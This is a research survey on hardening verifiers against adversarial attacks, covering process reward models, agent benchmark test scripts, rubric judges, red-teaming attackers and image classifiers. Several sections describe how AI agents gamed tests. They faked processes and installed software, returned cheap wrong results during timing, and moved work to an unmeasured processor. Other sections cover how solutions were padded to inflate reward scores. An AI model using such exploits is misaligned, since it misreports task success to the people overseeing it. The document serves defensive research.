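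Two of the models were most sensitive to reordering and two to padding. A developer who built a list of errors from Math-Shepherd's known weaknesses could easily prioritize the wrong ones for Qwen's model. RLHFlow-PRM's scores were only weakly related to correctness before the edits, so the edits had little to disrupt. The prompted model was the least affected of the rest, although it started with a lower correlation than the other four.

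The effect of padding partly depends on how a verifier combines its step scores. All five process reward models used the average. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and padding adds $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{pad}}$, the overall score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{pad}} - \bar r)$$

Adding four restatements that score 0.9 to a four-step solution that averages 0.6 raises its average score by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The restatements are true, so a process reward model may score them highly even in a wrong solution. Chi and Wang used the lowest step score instead of the average, so padding can't raise the overall score unless it changes how the model scores the original steps.

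With Qwen's model, padding raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions by more than a tenth. The edited solutions included correct ones, so this isn't an attack success rate. The change in correlation between scores and correctness is more informative. On Math-Shepherd, padding slightly lowered the average score but also weakened this correlation, while neutral filler text had almost no effect (a drop of 0.012).

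Shihab and colleagues describe their edits as simple and not adaptive, so a trained attacker would probably do more damage. They tried to detect the edits but did not retrain a process reward model on the edited solutions. Their best detection method flagged 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, with false alarms on 5% to 6% of ordinary solutions. These results are optimistic because the method compares each edited solution's score with the original's, which a developer facing a real attack wouldn't have.

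### Learning which errors to insert

Juneja and colleagues let an attacker learn which errors to insert instead of listing the errors themselves. The attacker gains a point only when the process reward model accepts a wrong step, and loses one if its step is still correct. The process reward model gets +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The two take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the solution steps the process reward model trains on are correct ones from a mathematics dataset, and the other half are the attacker's old and new errors.

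The errors can become subtler during training. In one example about rolling a die, the attacker first miscounted the odd numbers. Later, it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities instead of a weighted one. Someone writing a list of error types might well have missed the second error.

However, the labels still come from rules. A program compares each new step with the correct one. The new step has to stay fairly similar in wording, length and meaning, and the program then checks its values and units, and whether the conditions of any theorem hold. These rules may have contributed to the model's trouble with misapplied theorems, which the team attributes to the attacker's limited size. If the program fails to detect a misapplied theorem, it labels the step correct and the attacker loses a point for writing it, a problem that a larger attacker wouldn't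 solve.

#### Penalties against collapse

To keep the attacker varied, the objective includes both a KL penalty with weight $\tau$ and a bonus for entropy (unpredictability) with weight $c$. With $p^0_i$ as the starting probability of an attack and $r_i$ as its average reward, the best distribution is then

$$p^*_i \propto (p^0_i)^{\tau/(\tau+c)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i}{\tau+c}\right)$$

Both weights were 0.01. If two attacks are equally likely at the start and fool the model 60% and 50% of the time, the odds at the optimum still favor the first by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The entropy bonus helps rare attacks more directly, because the exponent of ½ reduces starting odds of 100 to 1 against them to 10 to 1.

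Removing the entropy bonus lowered the accuracy of a solver guided by the process reward model from 85.2% to 80.9%. Juneja and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus making training more stable. More varied attacks could also explain it, but the researchers applied the bonus to both players and didn't measure how varied the attacks were.

#### What the accuracy gains measure

Juneja and colleagues report that their process reward model raised solver accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier one, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data. A plain average of the individual scores they list, across four solvers and five benchmarks, gives somewhat smaller gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench, another unfamiliar set, is 5.2 points. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data,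 accuracy was slightly lower than with the earlier model. By either set of averages, the method seems to help more on unfamiliar problems.

They also adapted Bukharin and colleagues' attack method to process reward models. The adapted method did worse than their own by about 7 points with one solver and 22 with another, though the two methods used different training data. They did not compare their attacker with errors inserted by rule, so it is unclear how much the learning adds.

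All these figures measure how often a solver reaches the right answer when the process reward model helps choose its steps. The solver isn't an adversary, so the figures are weak evidence that the reward model would resist a new attacker.

A further experiment tested the process reward model harder by using its scores to train a 12-billion-parameter solver. The solver reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% when the earlier process reward model supplied the scores and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone. On JEEBench, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. True accuracy therefore rose when the solver was optimised against the scores, which is a good sign. But the solver was also rewarded for correct final answers throughout, so wrong work earned less reward. The team added up the step scores instead of averaging them, so a solver could have earned more reward by writing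 extra steps, and they don't report whether solutions got longer.

A direct test of resistance would be to freeze the finished process reward model and train a new attacker against it, as Anil and colleagues did with their toy verifiers.

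## Does repairing and attacking again bring out new weaknesses?

Variety can also come from a sequence of attacks. A narrow attacker earns reward from an exploit only while the exploit works, so after a repair it has to find another. Against the four-weakness verifier, an attacker that always uses the worst weakness would start with A. If every repair were perfect, it would then move on to B, C and D, and the worst case would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally zero. The attacker uses only one weakness per round, but over four rounds it covers everything a varied attacker could have covered at once. Attacking the worst weakness first also helps developers who can make only two repairs. They fix A and B, which leaves a worst case of 0.3, while fixing A, C and D would leave 0.6.

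Repairing and attacking again brings out new weaknesses only if each repair closes a weakness and keeps it closed. If a repair blocks only the exploits seen so far, the attacker can reword them and keep exploiting weakness A. If repairing weakness B reopens A, the process cycles between the two instead of reaching new ones.

The attacker also has to be able to find something else. Suppose its starting model writes attacks on B 2% of the time, but training on A has cut this to one in a million. In 1,000 attempts, the starting model is practically certain to write an attack on B, while the trained attacker's chance is

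$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the attacker's attacks on A now all fail, every attack in a group earns the same reward, so GRPO gives the attacker no training signal.

Finally, correct work must still pass. A verifier that rejects everything would end the sequence after one round without checking anything.

### Several exploits in one task

The best evidence on repeated repair comes from programmatic verifiers, not learned ones. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an AI agent uses a computer, for example to fix a program, and test scripts decide whether it succeeded. They first told three models to pass the tests for 1,860 tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the test code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks (22%) and succeeded in 3,632 runs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks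 with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, reports the same number of runs but counts 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968. The two counts of exploitable tasks differ only for one family of overlapping benchmarks.

Many tasks had more than one exploit. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display on a server. Agents passed the tests by faking the installed software, the running process or the tool that reports the screen sizes. A repair aimed at one exploit would leave the other two working. All three arguably depend on the same weakness, since the tests accept what the agent's own machine reports about itself.

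### The loop of attack, repair and validation

Before the loop starts, Zeng and colleagues separate the verifier from the agent. They copy only the files that the agent is supposed to produce into a fresh sandbox and run the tests there, which stops the agent from tampering with the tests directly. The loop then runs for up to 15 iterations:

1. **Attack.** An attacker reads the task, the current test code and the list of files to be copied. It gets three attempts to pass without doing the task. A judge model sets aside any honest solutions.
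2. **Repair.** A second agent studies the exploit and rewrites the tests, the agent's workspace or the list of files.
3. **Validate.** A reviewer model blocks repairs that weaken the tests or change what the task requires. A program then replays known correct solutions, all of which must pass. Last, a fresh agent has to solve the task from the original instructions alone.
4. **Attack again.** A repair that passes all three checks becomes the next target. Otherwise, the repairing agent gets the reasons for the rejection and can try again.

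The loop can stop early if all three attacks in an iteration fail. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak OpenAI model, ran the loop on Terminal Bench, a widely used set of tasks. Stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers to test whether a weaker model can prepare verifiers to withstand attacks from stronger ones.

### One repair or fifteen iterations

Zeng and colleagues also tried a single repair to find out whether repetition matters. They made at most 45 attempts to collect up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier, then gave all the successful attacks to the repairing agent at once. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, with three attempts per task. An informed attacker can read the current test code. The second column shows how often Opus 5 passed when it tried to do the task honestly.

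| Verifiers | Honest attempts that pass | Uninformed attacks that succeed | Informed attacks that succeed | Tasks with a successful informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Separated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| One repair, validated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| One repair, not validated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| Full loop, validated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 71.6% |
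| Full loop, not validated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 64.7% |

With validation, the full loop cut the success rate of informed attacks by 20 percentage points more than the single repair did, and honest attempts passed only slightly less often. Without validation, the loop cut it by 15 points more than the single repair, but also blocked many more honest attempts. In their main discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare the validated loop with the unvalidated single repair, which makes the gain look smaller than it probably is.

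Most of the improvement came early. The success rate of informed attacks fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two iterations, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. It was still falling slowly at the end.

After the repairs, an informed Opus 5 still exploited 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The other two test models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, exploited 61.8% and 58.8%. The repaired verifiers look much better against attackers that can't read the tests, since Opus 5 exploited only 17.6% of tasks without that access. Those conditions may be closer to training, although a model that trains on the same tasks for long enough could learn a lot about the tests from its rewards.

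Repeated attacks bring out few new weaknesses if the attacker can't explore well enough to find the next exploit. When the attacker inside the loop couldn't read the tests, the finished verifiers were barely better than the separated ones, and informed attacks succeeded against them 91.2% of the time. The success rate of uninformed attacks fell to 24.2% by the fifth iteration and then leveled off.

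### What the validation checks cost and saved

Leaving out all three checks lowered the success rate of informed attacks by another 5.6 points, but honest attempts then passed only 71.2% of the time instead of 91.2%. Most of this drop happened in the first two iterations. Part of the extra protection probably came from the verifier rejecting more attempts of all kinds, honest or not.

Removing one check at a time did less harm. Without the replay of known solutions, honest attempts passed 87.6% of the time. Without the fresh attempt at the task, they passed as often as before, but informed attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time, 10 points more than with the full loop. This is odd, because removing a check should only make repairs easier to accept. The fresh attempts may have given the repairing agent useful feedback, or the loop's results may vary a lot from run to run, in which case some of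 its 20-point advantage over a single repair could also be chance.

A fresh attempt can expose a faulty repair that stored solutions miss. In one task, which involved building an image classifier, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions. A new agent then wrote a correct solution that needed an extra file, which the repair had removed from the list of files to copy. The check rejected the repair, and the next version restored the file while keeping the new protection.

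Results on two other sets of tasks were similar but weaker. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the success rate of informed attacks by Opus 5 fell from 92.5% after separation to 81.1% after the loop. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, it fell from 95.1% to 74.2%. Pass rates for honest attempts fell more on SETA, where Gemini's dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%.

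### Repairs that don't hold

The earlier paper by Zhong and colleagues introduced the loop and gave its attacker access to the test code. It also shared repairs between tasks through a common store, which suits KernelBench because all its tasks use the same test program. The finished verifier for one KernelBench task contained repairs first written for 13 other tasks and none of its own. So variety between tasks can help, as well as variety over time.

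Its results show how each condition can fail. To save time on KernelBench, the team validated repairs only by replaying one reference solution per task. These solutions never used the standard method for loading custom GPU code, so the check could not catch repairs that blocked this method. The finished verifier rejected every attack in the test set, but also every honest solution. The repairing agent once noticed and fixed the problem, but later iterations copied the faulty repair back from the shared store.

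The team then had a model relax the two repairs responsible. The relaxed final verifier accepted 92% to 98% of honest solutions and still blocked all the test attacks. But not all the relaxed versions from earlier iterations were as robust. Uninformed attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 76% of the time against the original verifier, 2% against the relaxed version from the second iteration, 61% against the one from the fifth, and 0% from the eighth onwards. Before it was relaxed, the fifth version had blocked all of these attacks, but only while rejecting every honest solution too. Its strictness had hidden a weakness that the verifier from the second iteration mostly didn't have.

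The final figure of 0% is little evidence about attackers that can adapt, because the researchers generated the attacks once and replayed them against every version. They reasoned that an attacker with no view of the verifier would write the same attacks each time, which is sensible for uninformed attackers. In the later KernelBench experiments, uninformed attacks by Opus 5 never succeeded after hardening, while informed ones usually did.

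On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the earlier loop cut the success rate of uninformed attacks from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Repairs can also add weaknesses. When the attacker in the loop couldn't read the tests, the success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits rose from 42.9% before hardening to 50.7% after. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs added scripts these attacks could use, without fixing the weaknesses the attacks targeted.

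### Restarting the attacker against a repaired chat model

*Active Attacks*, by Yun and colleagues, applies the same idea to small chat models. It repairs the model and restarts the attacker every 1,000 steps in a 5,000-step run. Each restart also clears the attacker's store of old attacks. At the end, the method combines the successful attacks from all rounds and trains a final attacker to imitate them.

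Restarting the attacker addresses the exploration problem directly. In the example above, it would raise the probability of an attack on B from one in a million back to 2%. Tava didn't restart the attacker, and updating the defender only delayed the attacker's collapse. This is consistent with restarting being important, but the two studies also trained their attackers differently. Yun and colleagues don't report a version that repairs the chat model without restarting the attacker, so the separate effects of repairing and restarting are unknown.

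The headline result compares two copies of one chat model, one trained on attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet and the other on attacks from the new method. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained copy, while the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other copy. The 31.28% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so the reported 400-fold advantage is not very meaningful. The overall pattern is more reliable because it held across four chat models, where the new method's attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average and the GFlowNet's 0.2%. The new method's rate was between 24% and 31% for every model.

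Both methods made the same number of queries to the chat model and the toxicity classifier, so the new one's better results didn't come from making more attempts. The new method added about 6% to training time. The variety of topics rose with each round and levelled off after about five, by which time the attacks covered 6 of the classifier's 11 categories of harm.

Some of that variety may come from the classifier's mistakes, though. One printed attack asks for the usual treatment for tetanus, which the classifier counted as harmful specialised advice. An attacker that has to keep finding new successes may find more and more of these mistakes, and training on them teaches the chat model to refuse harmless questions. Yun and colleagues found that the repaired model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but these don't measure refusals of harmless questions.

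### Repairing the rubric of a learned verifier

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to repeated repair of a learned verifier. The verifier is a language model that uses a rubric to score answers, mostly to medical questions. Each question has its own rubric, written by a model, which is a weighted list of things an answer should include or avoid. The repairs rewrite the question and its rubric but don't change the verifier's weights.

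For each question, an attacker that can see the rubric tries to satisfy as many of its criteria as it can with an answer that helps the reader as little as possible. For comparison, the same model also answers the question honestly, this time with the rubric hidden. The attack wins unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, and by this standard nearly 99% of the rubrics were exploitable. The repair step then proposes new criteria, keeping a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the attack doesn't, and a negative one only if the attack meets it and the honest answer doesn't. The attacker then tries again on the rewritten rubric, and the method adopts the rewrite only if the attack's lead over the honest answer has shrunk. Each question gets at most two rounds of repair.

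The new attack sometimes wins against the repaired rubric too, and Dai and colleagues count every such win as a new loophole. But the attacker could win by exploiting the same vague criterion in different words. It could even win while scoring lower than the honest answer, as long as the difference is less than 0.20. A second win therefore shows that the repair was incomplete, but not that the attacker found a new weakness.

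A 9-billion-parameter model scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a medical benchmark when the attacker and the repairs were added to a training method that already improved its own questions and rubrics. This result compares repair with no repair, so it doesn't show what the second round of attack and repair adds.

### New weaknesses, more attempts or better repairs?

The number of attacks doesn't seem to explain the full loop's advantage over a single repair. Both could make up to 45 attack attempts per task. After two iterations, the loop had used at most six, and informed attacks already succeeded less often (76.8%) than after the validated single repair (83.3%). But the loop spent much more on everything else. Its estimated cost for 105 tasks was about \$153, compared with \$25 for the single repair, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the whole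 gap to repeated attacks.

Better repairs probably explain a good part of it. In a SETA task about managing a group of worker programs, the attacker first faked the messages that workers leave when they shut down. The repair checked for real processes, so the second attack altered a worker, and the third used imitations. After each of these two attacks, the repair added another check that the workers were genuine. The fourth attack replaced the workers with better imitations, and the repair then stopped the submitted program from changing the original workers. Three further attacks failed, as did all three informed attacks by Opus 5. The four successful attacks seem to have exploited one weakness that took four repairs to close, rather than four separate weaknesses.

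A KernelBench task gives clearer evidence of new weaknesses. The first three attacks tampered with the reference answers or copied them. After repairs prevented this, the attacker computed correct results when the verifier was checking them, but returned wrong ones that took little computation when it was measuring speed. The next repair checked the timed results too. Every timed run had the same input, so the attacker computed one correct answer and reused it. The loop stopped after a repair that changed the input for each timed run. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer didn't measure.

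The gain therefore probably comes from both finding new weaknesses and making better repairs, but none of these studies measures how much each contributes. One way to test this would be to repair the verifier against the fixed collection of 15 attacks one at a time, validating every repair but never searching for new attacks. If informed attacks then succeeded about 63% of the time, smaller and better-checked repairs would explain most of the advantage, whereas a success rate still around 83% would suggest that the advantage comes from the new attacks.

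Repeated repair may be harder with learned verifiers that need retraining. A programmer can add a check to a test script without changing the others, but retraining changes many weights at once and could reopen an old weakness. Training on attacks from every round should reduce that risk. Yun and colleagues did this for their final chat models, and Kirchner and colleagues similarly trained each new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers.

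## Does training on varied attacks protect against attacks of other kinds?

A repair is more useful if it also stops attack methods that weren't used to make it. Researchers can measure this with a cross-attack test, in which they repair a separate copy of a system using each method's attacks, then try every method against every copy. Suppose one method exploits weaknesses A and B of the four-weakness verifier and another exploits only A. Perfectly repairing the weaknesses found by the first method would stop both methods, but repairing the one found by the second would leave the attacks on B working. A lopsided result like this suggests that the first method's attacks cover more weaknesses.

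Kwon and colleagues ran such a test on a small chat model, with their own attacker, Stable-GFlowNet, among the methods.

### How Stable-GFlowNet trains its attacker

Stable-GFlowNet compares attacks in pairs so that it doesn't have to estimate $Z$, the total reward of all possible attacks:

$$L(y_1, y_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

Suppose two attacks have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker writes the first nine times as often as the second. The loss is $(\log 9 - \log 1.2)^2 \approx 4.1$, and it falls to zero when the attacker writes the first 1.2 times as often, which is the ratio of their rewards. The average loss over pairs the attacker writes is twice the variance of $\log \pi(y) - \log R(y)$, so it can be zero only if $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $R(y)$ across all the attacks the attacker can write, which is the usual GFlowNet target.

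Two filters deal with misleading rewards. The first ignores a pair unless one reward is more than about 1.65 times the other, because the chat model's replies vary between attempts and a smaller difference may be noise. The second removes gibberish, which toxicity classifiers sometimes score as moderately harmful. It gives an attack no reward if the average log probability of its seven least likely tokens, according to a reference language model, is too low. Because it uses only seven tokens, it doesn't favour short attacks as Lee and colleagues' naturalness reward did.

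To measure variety, Kwon and colleagues group the successful attacks among 1,024 attempts by embedding similarity and count each group as one "unique attack". They found 14 with a naturalness reward and the ordinary loss. Replacing that reward with the gibberish filter raised the number to 67, the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and the noise filter raised it to 121. Comparing pairs may not be essential, since using a batch average in place of $Z$ gave 106. The main advantage of comparing pairs is that it makes the noise filter possible.

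### The cross-attack results

All the attackers except Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kwon and colleagues used Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attacker that another team had trained, without retraining it. For each repair, they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to refuse one method's attacks and the harmful requests in two public collections. The last five columns show how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

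| Attacks from | Unique attacks before repair | No repair | Repaired on GFlowNet | Repaired on Jailbreak-R1 | Repaired on Rainbow Teaming | Repaired on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 3 | 91.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Novelty rewards | 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
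| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

The 66.1% for Rainbow Teaming is probably a misprint. The same paper elsewhere reports only 38 successes in 1,024 attempts (3.7%) and describes the method's success rate as low when discussing the results.

Plain reinforcement learning and Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about equally often against the unrepaired model, but plain reinforcement learning found 3 unique attacks and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. No copy of the model was repaired on plain reinforcement learning's attacks, so the best comparison for the effect of variety is between Stable-GFlowNet and the older GFlowNet, which used the same attacker model and had a similar success rate but found only 18 unique attacks. Repairing the model on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cut the older GFlowNet's success rate to 0.03%,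 while repairing it on the older GFlowNet's attacks left Stable-GFlowNet's success rate at 22.5%.

That comparison tests each repair on the other method's attacks, which favors the broader attacker both times. Attacks from the remaining methods are a more neutral test, and the gap there is much smaller. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded 3.0% of the time after the GFlowNet repair and 0.6% after the Stable-GFlowNet repair. For Rainbow Teaming, the rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. But these attacks seldom worked even before the repairs, so they couldn't have revealed a large difference.

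### Why did 18 unique attacks protect better than 75?

Variety alone did not determine protection. The copy repaired on the GFlowNet's 18 unique attacks did much better against Stable-GFlowNet than the copies repaired on Jailbreak-R1's 75 or Rainbow Teaming's 33.

Part of the reason may be that the last two methods supplied so few successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues copied the attacks of weak methods until each set had about 900 examples. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, so each would appear about 12 times, and each of Rainbow Teaming's would appear about 24 times. The GFlowNet had about 960 successes, but they were extremely repetitive, with a total vocabulary of about 78 words, so counting them as 960 different attacks would be misleading.

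A shared writing style could matter more. Both GFlowNets began with the same model, which Kwon and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same harmful requests, and both then trained against the same chat model. Jailbreak-R1, by contrast, writes long scenarios that it learned to use against other models. A copy repaired on the GFlowNet's attacks might therefore recognise Stable-GFlowNet's writing style, much as Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers could recognise a prover. Repeating the test with Stable-GFlowNet built on a different attacker model would help to check this.

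The results are also harder to interpret because every repair included the two public collections. Plain reinforcement learning's success rate fell from 91.7% to almost nothing on all four repaired copies, including the one whose training included only a few dozen successful Rainbow Teaming attacks. The public collections may have been enough to cause this drop. Repairing a fifth copy on those collections alone would show how much each method's attacks added.

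Greater strictness could also explain some of the protection. The older GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against the copy repaired on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, and 4.7% of the time against the copy repaired on the GFlowNet's own. Stable-GFlowNet may have found the same weaknesses and more, or the copy repaired on its attacks may have refused more requests of every kind. Kwon and colleagues didn't measure how often the copies refused harmless requests. They tested only general knowledge, on which every copy scored within 0.3 points of the original.

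The advantage of strong attacks may not carry over to other models. Yun and colleagues collected attacks against a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model and used them to repair nine larger ones. Copies of the original model repaired with GFlowNet attacks resisted 89% of attacks, compared with 49% for copies repaired with attacks written by a prompted model. Across the nine larger models, the averages were 77% and 75%. Attacks from plain reinforcement learning gave 73%, and only the attacks that Yun and colleagues collected by repeatedly repairing the original model did well, at 99%. Attacks can therefore be strong because they fit one model's weaknesses, in which case repairing other models with them may help very little.

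### Changing only the training attacks

A cleaner experiment keeps the repair method fixed and changes the attacks. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, without giving it example attacks, and repaired the model on the attacks that succeeded. They then repeated the repair using attacks from PAIR, which rewrites a request in response to each refusal.

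The tests used five attack methods: PAIR, a tree search, a genetic search, persuasion techniques and translation into less common languages. Each reply got a score from 0 to 1, with refusals at 0 and specific, convincing harmful answers near 1. Repairing the model on the trained attacker's output lowered the average score by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272, while repairing it on PAIR's output lowered the score by 28.6%. The PAIR-trained model did well against PAIR but poorly against the other methods.

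It is less clear that variety produced this protection. Markasserithodi and colleagues credit their attacker's freedom to find its own strategies, but they also say it settled on fictional framings, which are common in existing attacks. Training against a narrow range of attacks can protect against many others if they use the same strategy. Protection was weaker against attacks less similar to those used in training. PAIR's scores fell by only 20% to 28%, and the score for translated attacks rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two sets of requests.

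The repair also made the model less helpful. It still answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe requests designed to look risky, and only 8% of those set in games or stories. Its score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Unless the PAIR-trained model became equally strict, part of the gap between the two models is due to strictness.

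### Image classifiers and several kinds of attack

Researchers studied this question in image classifiers years earlier. There, an attack is a small change to a picture that makes the classifier get it wrong, although a person would still recognise it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against several kinds of change, including faint noise added to every pixel, changes with a limited total size that could alter a few pixels a lot, and rotating and shifting the picture.

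The strictest measure is union accuracy. If $c_{ik}$ is 1 when the classifier labels picture $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 otherwise, then over $n$ pictures it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k c_{ik}$$

Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every kind of attack, so it can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging kind.

On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained on faint noise labelled 71.0% of pictures correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between faint noise and concentrated changes. A classifier trained only on concentrated changes labelled 53.1% correctly when the attacker had the same choice, so protection carried over much better in that direction. Training on both kinds gave 61.1%. Results from the best single-purpose classifiers suggest that 66.2% was possible if combining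 the two lost no accuracy, so the combination lost about five points. Tramèr and Boneh found that such losses were usually between five and ten points, and that the computing needed for training grew in proportion to the number of kinds of attack.

#### When two kinds of protection conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. They consider a simple problem in which a model predicts a label, $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue that usually equals the label and many weak clues that are each very slightly correlated with it. Small changes spread across all the clues can reverse the weak clues' correlation with the label but can't flip the strong clue. A large change concentrated on a few clues can flip the strong one but barely affects the weak ones as a group.

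An example labelled $+1$ after a faint-noise attack has the same distribution as an example labelled $-1$ after a concentrated attack. In both, the strong clue usually points to $+1$ and the weak clues lean towards $-1$. A classifier that gets more of one right must therefore get more of the other wrong, so its average error across the two kinds of attack can't be below one half.

#### Attacks outside the training set

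A classifier trained to resist each kind of attack may still be vulnerable when an attacker combines them. A CIFAR10 classifier trained on both faint noise and rotation classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either one for each image, but only 56.0% when the attacker could also apply weaker versions of both at once. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

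Training on several kinds of attack can also hide a classifier's weaknesses from some attacks without fixing them. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on three kinds of pixel change, it seemed to resist attacks that followed its gradients. But it had learned to ignore small pixel values, so those attacks had no gradient to follow. Attacks that didn't need gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

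Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers on kinds of attack missing from their training, such as simulated fog, snow and warping. They scored each classifier by comparing its accuracy under each attack with that of a classifier trained against that attack, with 100 meaning equal accuracy. Training on one kind of pixel noise raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.7% to 76.8%. Adding a second kind doubled the computing and raised the best score only to 50.9. But both kinds were pixel noise, so the second probably added little variety.

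Training against stronger attacks of a single kind could even reduce robustness to other kinds. With faint noise, allowing stronger attacks during training raised the score against that noise from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on the unseen kinds from 42.3 to 31.8. Random variety helped somewhat, even without an adversary. A method that mixes random alterations of each training picture raised the score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

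Recent classifiers still have this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published classifiers and found that their worst-case accuracy across several kinds of pixel noise was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy against one kind, which is the usual measure. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) improved on earlier training methods, but on a set of photographs with 100 classes, its classifier had a union accuracy of 39.65%, compared with 73.58% on unaltered photographs.

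### How close are these systems to a verifier?

The proof about conflicting protections shouldn't apply to an ideal verifier. The proof depends on attacks that make examples with different labels look the same, but a wrong argument still contains its mistake however the attacker presents it. Protections could still conflict in a real verifier that relies on superficial clues. If training on padded attacks makes it more likely to reject long solutions, it might also become more likely to accept short ones with missing steps.

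Chat models can often stop a whole group of attacks by refusing any request with a suspicious form, and ordinary users may seldom notice. A verifier that did this would also reject correct proofs, because they use the same theorems, cases and conversions as the wrong ones.

A classifier that judges text is somewhat closer to a verifier. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) trained one to detect malicious instructions in the input to AI applications. The classifier scored 100% when the test prompts were a random sample of the same data. With three types of attack left out of training, it scored 75.5%, not much better than the 66% it would get by flagging everything. It caught 88% of unseen attacks that split an instruction into parts, but only 18% of those that encoded it. Neither four times as much training data nor a larger model helped.

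Adding just 24 examples of the split and encoded types raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the classifier had mostly learned to flag prompts for their form. When Akhi tried new encodings, it caught 96.0% of the malicious prompts, but the share of harmless ones it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The added examples were all malicious, so the training data contained no harmless encoded messages.

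Protection seems to carry over better when new attacks closely resemble those used in training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of attack out of training at a time and got nearly perfect detection for three types that closely resembled others in the training data, but more distinctive strategies were harder to detect. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. Protection may have carried over so well because all four families had the same goal of getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

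In one encouraging result for learned verifiers, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* trained them to reject the opening lines of solutions when nothing followed. Their false positive rate was then close to zero on each of the paper's ten empty replies. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they still judged answers about as well as GPT-4o, so they hadn't just become stricter. Training on one kind of attack was enough here, probably because a single rule, to reject replies with no content, covers all ten. A rule that simple is unlikely to cover both a misapplied theorem and a missing case.

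## How much attack strength should be given up for variety?

An attacker has a limited number of attempts and training steps, and developers can train on only so many repair examples. Using more of these on unfamiliar attacks leaves fewer for attacks that already work. In Tava's experiments, attacks that resembled earlier successes did better, so rewarding an attacker for being different pushes it toward attacks that are less likely to succeed.

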